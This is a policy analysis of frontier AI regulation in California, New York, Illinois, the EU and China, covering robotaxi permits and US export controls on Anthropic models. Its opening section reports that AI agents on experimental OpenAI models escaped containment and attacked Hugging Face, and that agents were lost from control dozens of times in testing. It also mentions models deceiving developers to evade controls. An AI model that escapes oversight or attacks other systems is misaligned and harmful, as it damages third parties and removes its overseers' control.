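That last change soon mattered because of an attack in July 2026. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

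California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A serious cyberattack that injures nobody can therefore fall outside all four.

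This is a serious flaw in a law meant to give the government early warning. The Lion Air flight that landed safely the day before the first 737 MAX crash had injured nobody either, and it was the most useful warning anyone received. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

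### Alleged breaches so far

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage by a model at that level, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

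Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's answer that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. But OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that kind of independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and thought the wording was clear. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

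The second dispute is easier for an outsider to check. In May, OpenAI committed in its legally required Frontier Governance Framework to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported in September that the Midas Project had found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

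OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its separate Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that document contains no assessment of loss of control. Arguing that it assigned the tiers privately would be a weak defence, because SB 53 also requires a summary of the results when the model comes out.

Neither allegation has led to a publicly reported penalty.

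### California turns to older laws

California has moved faster over the Hugging Face attack. It announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states had also demanded answers from the company. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball mentions reports that a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate.

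In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company broke its own internal policies and told the public its experiments were strictly controlled while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI "stonewalled" the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on these claims.

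The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The older laws have advantages for the state. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public on any subject, whereas SB 53 bans them only when they concern catastrophic risk or the framework. Under the older laws, a court can also order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties.

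Private groups are trying the same route. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations ask a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private claimants must have lost money or property, but California's highest court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to deal with the practice it complains about.

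It is an open question whether a private group could use the unfair competition law to enforce a developer's framework. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but a group seeking only a court order would not be asking for that penalty. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the same court let customers base an unfair competition claim on a federal banking statute that they could not enforce directly. A developer would reply that the legislature meant only the Attorney General to enforce SB 53.

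### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the developer had promised in its safety documents. The governor's amendments removed that ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that the amendments also brought the Act close to California's law.

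*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences between the two states' laws as minor but meaningful. A developer in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

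With SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, Illinois has gone further in verifying compliance. The largest developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations in which industry was heavily involved. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other American law requires such audits.

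The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors will judge a developer against its own framework. If that framework commits the company to "appropriate" testing, an auditor can confirm little more than that some testing took place.

The three laws otherwise have much in common. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They use the same computing threshold, and a comparison by the consultancy KPMG (2026) shows that they also share a $500 million revenue threshold. None requires a state official to approve a model. The law firm Akerman likens the Illinois approach to securities law, which requires companies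 to disclose their risks and leaves buyers to judge them.

### What the EU requires

Since August 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models. These duties are separate from its rules for high-risk systems. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. As in California, a provider does not need permission to release a model.

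Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, with some exceptions for open-source models. In Europe, the triage vendor could therefore demand this information from the developer, while under SB 53 it gets only what the developer publishes.

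The Act places further duties on providers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The provider must test the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The main difference from SB 53 is that these duties apply even if the provider's own framework does not mention them. A European regulator can therefore object that a safeguard is inadequate, while a Californian one can object only that the developer failed to follow its own framework, or misled people about it.

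Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that sets out the detail, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, developers are expected to write a framework, set risk thresholds in advance and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, or shortly after in some cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

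Signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory that departs from it does not automatically break the Act. But a company that does not sign has to show the Commission another way that it meets its duties. The Code gives companies a convenient way to prove compliance and gives officials a text that the companies did not write alone.

The Code also covers a broader range of incidents than SB 53. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including a cyberattack, within five days, even if no one is hurt. An event like the Hugging Face attack would fit that description far better than California's. OpenAI could still dispute whether the duty covered experimental models it had not put on the European market.

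The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The triage vendor could complain to the AI Office about a developer that withheld required information. A lack of fines in the first few months would mean little, since the Commission took two years to fine the social network X under another digital law.

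### What a breach can cost

The EU can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares this with the American maximums for two hypothetical developers.

| Maximum penalty | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |
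| SB 53 before the cut: $10 million | 2% | 0.1% |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| EU: 3% or €15 million | Slightly over 3%, because €15 million is the higher figure | 3%, or $300 million |

For the larger developer, the EU's maximum penalty is 300 times SB 53's. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. If it would lose $20 million in sales by delaying a release for a week to finish a test that its framework promised, a $1 million penalty would give it no financial reason to wait, even if the penalty were certain to be imposed. Nor would the original $10 million penalty have been enough. A flat penalty is hardest on the smallest company the law covers, although the largest companies probably have the most dangerous models.

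The total also depends on how a court counts violations, and the penalty section has no rule for this. The Midas Project's September allegation concerns three releases, each with four missing tiers. If the Attorney General proved it, OpenAI's maximum penalty would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier did.

The number of violations can matter more than the penalty for each. California's unfair competition law allows the state up to $2,500 per violation, but a deceptive statement that reaches many people can count as many violations. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation under that law and a related one on false advertising. OpenAI may therefore face larger penalties under the unfair competition law than under the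 law California wrote for AI.

The patient in the triage case would receive none of this money, whichever of these laws the developer broke.

### Useful evidence or vague promises?

Supporters of these laws argue that governments do not yet know enough to write good technical rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, called for a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong, but that waiting leaves people exposed. If companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, it argues, officials can learn from this before they write stricter rules. Some contributors to the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that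 receives incident reports, so they have a stake in the system they describe, though the argument can still be judged on its merits.

The argument for flexibility is strong. If a 2023 statute had required Anthropic's quick biology tests, developers would now have to produce inconclusive evidence to comply.

SB 53 has already helped a small nonprofit, the Midas Project, check one of the largest developers. Without a published framework, the group could not have noticed that OpenAI's risk tiers were missing. But the public cannot see the summaries of internal risks, and the law did not require the most alarming incident of 2026 to be reported. The state's first annual report on incidents is not due until January 2027, and it will give only anonymous totals.

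Critics worry that a developer can protect itself by promising little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The February dispute supports this concern. OpenAI's defence relied on wording that it admitted was ambiguous, and a court might well accept a reasonable reading of an ambiguous promise. Under a precise rule, OpenAI would not have had that defence. Fraud and deception claims already give developers an incentive to keep their promises vague, and SB 53 adds to that incentive.

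So far the danger lies mostly in the incentives. OpenAI published its four categories and three tiers in May 2026, after the first accusation against it, although the law would have accepted something much looser. Customers, investors and European regulators also read these documents, and a company that wants to look responsible has reasons to be specific. A small penalty may even encourage precise promises, because a company risks little by making them, but it also gives the company little reason to keep them when doing so becomes expensive.

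Higher penalties alone would not solve this, since they would give developers more reason to write vaguely. They would work better alongside minimum requirements of the kind the EU imposes, which a developer cannot avoid by committing to less in its own documents. If OpenAI keeps the risk tiers in the next revision of its framework and starts to publish the results, that will be good evidence for the view of SB 53's supporters. If it deletes the tiers, it will have to explain why within 30 days, but SB 53 gives California no power to make it restore them.

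## Checking whether the AI system needs clearance before use

SB 53 lets a developer release a model without permission, but some AI systems already need it. A company must hold a state permit to run driverless taxis in California, and officials can restrict that permit within days. The EU will require a formal assessment of high-risk AI from December 2027, although most providers will carry it out themselves. China's "filing" procedure for public chatbots works much like a licence. The hospital's triage tool would already need an outside body's certificate in the EU because it is a medical device.

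### Driverless cars in California

The California Vehicle Code's *Section 38750* bars anyone from operating an autonomous vehicle on public roads, outside approved testing, until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the manufacturer's application. Under federal law, carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets national safety standards, and no federal agency approves it before sale. A robotaxi's maker can therefore certify the brakes itself but needs the DMV's approval for the driving software.

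The California DMV issued stricter rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck.

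Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they killed people less often than human drivers did. The American rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the distance is:

−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) = about 275 million miles

That is 5,500 times California's 50,000-mile minimum for a car. Driving 50,000 miles can expose common faults, but it gives almost no information about rare fatal ones.

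The DMV must therefore rely heavily on other evidence. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an applicant must describe its safety case, covering the driving system, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations, and submit data on collisions, hard braking and vehicles that became stuck. The company signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can ask for more information or consult outside experts. The application fee is $3,275, compared with about $4.6 million for a new drug, so it will not pay for much expert review.

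The company must also show that it can pay at least $5 million in claims, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. This minimum is the same for any fleet size and does not limit what the company owes.

A permit has no expiry date, but a company needs further approval to add a road type, area or vehicle model, or to raise the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) describes one such change, which opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Routine software updates are not on the list of changes that need approval, so the permit controls where a car drives more closely than which software version it runs. However, the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys autonomous functions it never disclosed.

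Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The April rules did not change the commission's requirements, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### The Cruise suspension

On the night of October 2, 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

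Cruise met state officials the next day. According to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023), the video that officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had then moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency and received the full video on October 13. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that employees had tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection may have interrupted it, and that the employees had failed to point out the dragging.

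The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, effective immediately. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites the agency's powers to act when vehicles are unsafe, when a manufacturer misrepresents safety information, and when public safety requires an immediate stop to testing. Police could impound any driverless test car that Cruise kept running. The company could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in place meanwhile. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

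San Francisco had less power than the DMV over robotaxis on its own streets. The city had asked the Public Utilities Commission to require robotaxis to meet safety standards before expanding. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023) repeated a call for the commission to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion.

Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension. It later paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency, a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report, and $112,500 to the commission. These penalties were small for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, though it was not the only reason the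 funding ended.

The permit did not protect Cruise from the pedestrian's claim. The press reported a settlement of $8 million to $12 million, so the $5 million in funding that California requires would not have covered this one injury.

### The bar on Waymo's freeway driving

The DMV moved faster against Waymo. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. By November 11, the DMV had barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways, though the public did not hear about the order until November 17.

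The California DMV's freeway restriction on Waymo covers commercial rides and driverless tests, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard". Two sections of the April rules, 228.22 and 228.24, allow an immediate restriction on that ground. If Waymo requests a hearing, the DMV must hold one within 21 days, but the request does not pause the order.

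Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority, to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The company cites an 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. Even if that figure is right, an average over all roads can hide a serious weakness in one setting, and road workers are most exposed to this weakness. The DMV was right not to wait for an injury. Its action also disrupted passengers less than in the Cruise case, because it barred the service from one type of road and left the rest running. The FAA had a harder choice with the 737 MAX, since grounding an aircraft stops all its flights.

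The DMV was less successful at checking Waymo's earlier repairs. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar incidents on May 18. Waymo had paused its freeway rides, recalled its software and resumed service, but its cars drove into construction zones again. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has given no date for lifting the ban.

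### A hiring tool under the EU AI Act

A company that wants to sell in the EU software that ranks job applicants must first work out whether the software is high-risk. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the AI is part of a product, such as a lift or medical device, that already needs an outside assessment under EU law. The second is when its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and policing.

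Ranking applicants is on the list. A provider can claim an exception for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not for one that profiles people, as this system does. The provider itself decides whether the exception applies and must document its reasoning.

Self-classification is a weak point. In 2023 the German institute appliedAI could not clearly classify 40% of the 106 business AI systems it assessed under the draft Act. New York City requires employers to publish independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but lets them decide whether their tools are covered. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell which.

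Once the company accepts that its tool is high-risk, it must manage the tool's risks, control the quality of its data, design the tool so that people can oversee it, and test its accuracy and security. It must record all this in a technical file, along with how the tool works and its known limits. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for developing, testing and monitoring the tool.

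The conformity assessment comes next. For a hiring tool, the provider checks its own quality system and technical file, and confirms that it developed the tool as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking to show buyers that the product meets EU requirements, and registers the tool in an EU database. It can start selling the tool without waiting for an official to read the file.

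National market surveillance authorities can later demand the file and, in some circumstances, the training data and source code. If the tool breaks the rules or endangers people, they can order the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it.

Selling the hiring tool without a self-assessment will be illegal, but a self-assessment is not permission from a public authority. The declaration makes the company legally responsible for compliance and gives officials a document to hold it to, but it does not give them a chance to refuse the tool before it is sold. If the company misjudges its own product, applicants may miss out on jobs before anyone outside the company reviews the file.

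### When an outside body must agree

The Act requires a notified body to assess some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, unless the provider has fully applied official EU standards. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. AI in a regulated product follows the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

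A notified body examines the provider's quality system and technical file, and can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate. If it issues one, its identification number appears beside the CE marking. Looking for that number is the quickest way for a buyer to tell whether someone other than the seller took part in the assessment.

Most notified bodies are private organisations that the applicant chooses and pays. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French firm that secretly filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that a notified body did not have to make surprise visits or test the implants unless it had evidence of a problem. A French appeals court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021. EU law now requires unannounced audits for medical devices that need such a certificate.

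### The new dates and the fines

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, largely because the technical standards were late.

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged | €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue |
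| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

A company that gives authorities or notified bodies false information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its annual revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit. A smaller hiring vendor with €20 million in revenue could therefore be fined at most €600,000 (3% of its revenue) for breaking the high-risk rules.

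Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities must eventually comply. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change the design as little as possible.

### The triage tool in Europe

The delay matters less for the hospital's tool, because EU medical device law already applies. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second of four main risk levels, and in a higher class if a mistake could cause serious harm or death. A missed emergency can kill a patient, so the tool would probably be in one of the top two classes. The vendor would need a notified body's certificate, which lasts up to five years, before selling the tool.

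Annex III of the AI Act also lists emergency patient triage systems. Under that entry alone, the vendor could assess its own compliance. But because the tool is also a medical device, the vendor must follow the medical device procedure, and the notified body will also check the AI Act's requirements once they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed leaving most AI requirements for medical devices to medical device law. This would reduce the overlap, but the vendor would still need a certificate.

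If the developer replaced the underlying model, the vendor would have to decide whether this was a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment under the AI Act. Changes that the vendor planned and documented in the original assessment do not count, and the FDA's change control plans work in a similar way. The developer has separate duties as a provider of a general-purpose model, but it does not need a certificate for the vendor's tool.

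The hospital will also have duties, such as assigning trained staff to oversee the tool and keeping the tool's logs. Its duties could be much heavier if it used a general-purpose chatbot to rank arriving patients instead of the vendor's tool. It could then become the provider of a high-risk system itself and have to meet the requirements that the vendor would have met.

The injured patient could complain to a market surveillance authority, and a CE marking does not prevent a claim for damages under EU product liability law.

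### China's filing for public chatbots

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those that use a foreign model. A provider must complete a security assessment and a filing if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which officials read broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. Companies that use generative AI only internally or for research are exempt. A triage tool used only by hospital staff would therefore probably not need this filing, though it could need approval as a medical device.

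The provider applies to its provincial internet regulator, which passes the application to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A product that only connects to a model already on the national list can usually go through a simpler provincial registration.

A technical document from February 2024, which later became a national standard, sets out the tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of individuals' rights, and inaccuracy in specialised services such as medical advice. Some of the thresholds are precise:

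| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses to discuss anything political.

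The provider can run these tests itself or hire someone to run them, but officials also test the model. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that passing took months of guessing and adjusting.

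In practice, companies wait for clearance before opening a service to the public. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on August 31, when the first group of companies received clearance. On paper, the requirement looks more like a notice than a licence, because the separate rules on algorithms, to which the Measures refer, give a provider ten working days after launch to file.

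A provider that launches without clearance can receive a warning or an order to correct the problem, and in serious cases an order to suspend the service. It can also face fines under other laws on cybersecurity and data. A provider without approval can lose access to the market even before officials act. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the Measures took effect. In April 2025, regulators began a campaign against unfiled services and other abuses, and within about two months they reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products.

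The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 611 by November 1, 2025. Another 306 had used the lighter registration by then. The system has not stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots, but the totals do not show how many applicants failed, gave up or weakened their products to pass.

For a public chatbot, then, the filing is effectively an approval. It is a much less useful template for controlling dangerous capabilities, because most of the tests concern a chatbot's answers to users. A model could pass them and still be good at breaking into other companies' computers. Providers also reassess their own models after important updates, so the state's control is strongest at launch.

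### The three systems under the five questions

California's DMV has the most practical control over a system already in use, because it can withdraw a single permission until the company proves it has fixed the fault. The EU's rules will cover many more kinds of AI, but authorities often won't encounter a self-assessed product until it has caused trouble. China tightly controls market entry but gives companies little explanation of its decisions.

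| Question | Driverless cars in California | High-risk AI in the EU, once the rules apply | Public generative AI in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the activity unlawful without a yes? | Yes | Only if a notified body or authority must agree; otherwise the provider's own declaration is enough | In practice, yes for most public chatbots |
| Who decides, on whose evidence? | The DMV, on the company's test data and safety case | The provider or a notified body, on the provider's technical file | Internet regulators, on the company's tests and their own |
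| Can the yes be conditioned or withdrawn? | Yes, immediately if there is an imminent hazard | Notified bodies can withdraw certificates; authorities can order any unsafe system off the market | Yes, officials can order changes or suspend the service |
| What sanction follows a breach, and who may seek it? | Restriction or suspension by the DMV; police can impound cars | Fines and recalls, by national authorities; anyone may complain to them | Warnings, suspension and fines, by government agencies |
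| Who pays for harm, and does the permission change that? | The company can owe damages and must show $5 million in funding; the permit bars no claim | The provider or user can owe damages; the CE marking bars no claim | The provider can owe damages; the filing grants no immunity |

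## Checking whether a government can stop a release without a licensing law

American law does not require a developer to get permission before it releases a general-purpose model. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours by sending the company a letter under export law. It is doubtful whether export law covers people who use a model over the internet. OpenAI also limited a release because officials asked it to.

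### The June 2 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

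The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Officials would help choose those partners. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the president had dropped a planned 90-day window after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to China.

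The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no law. But this disclaimer limits only what agencies can do under that section, and another provision preserves their powers under other laws. R Street calls what happened ten days later the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but Commerce did not need authority from the order to use its existing export powers.

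### The June 12 letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They were one model with different safeguards, as were the later 5.1 versions. Anthropic offered Mythos only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access to it. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and said the requirement would last "until further notice". A deliberate violation of the export statute can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. California's SB 53 has a similar maximum fine but no prison term.

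The letter applied to foreign nationals both abroad and inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Americans could lawfully keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell who was American. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company announced it was disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed online.

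Lutnick had formally required a licence rather than a shutdown, but the requirement took effect immediately, so Anthropic had to withdraw the models before it could apply for a licence.

### How export law reached a chatbot

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology and software as well as physical goods. Exporters can usually look up whether a product needs a licence. But the bureau can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export, without first publishing a proposed rule or inviting comments.

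Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a broader public rule. But a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

Lutnick could reach people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the release counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a visiting colleague from China may need a licence, even though the designs never leave the country.

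Lutnick cited two main provisions. One, section 744.22 of the regulations, concerns military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms that Lutnick gave the risk of diversion to such users as the reason. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a rule about certain countries is an odd basis for restricting people of every nationality, and that the letter did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible.

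The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that accompanies this power. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted and whether other companies' models had the same capability. A company applying for a drug approval or a robotaxi permit can find most answers to such questions in published rules.

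### Whether using a model is an export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's legal authority "plausible" but the facts "murky", and separated three things that Commerce might be trying to control.

The first is the model's weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so a rule about them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers the company might need to fix the problem.

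A government could also control particular answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon could arguably qualify.

Access to the running model is the hardest to bring under existing export-control law. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software remotely. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests House members doubted the existing law went that far. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to justify a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

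The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical. It argues that a person who types a question and reads the reply has not received the model's technology, because they never see its weights, design or source code. The bureau said in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through "distillation", which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this with recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can sometimes do this, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

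The comparison is strong but not conclusive, because developers can automate distillation, and Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories do it. Still, the risk of distillation would justify limits on mass querying much better than it would justify a ban on every foreign user.

Although their titles suggest more disagreement, Rozenshtein and the essay both accept that releasing weights can be an export, and both doubt that ordinary remote use is one. Rozenshtein wrote before Bloomberg published the letter in which Lutnick restricted the models themselves without identifying any dangerous kind of answer. Those terms make the essay's doubts about the order Commerce issued more persuasive, although a narrower order about weights would probably have survived a legal challenge.

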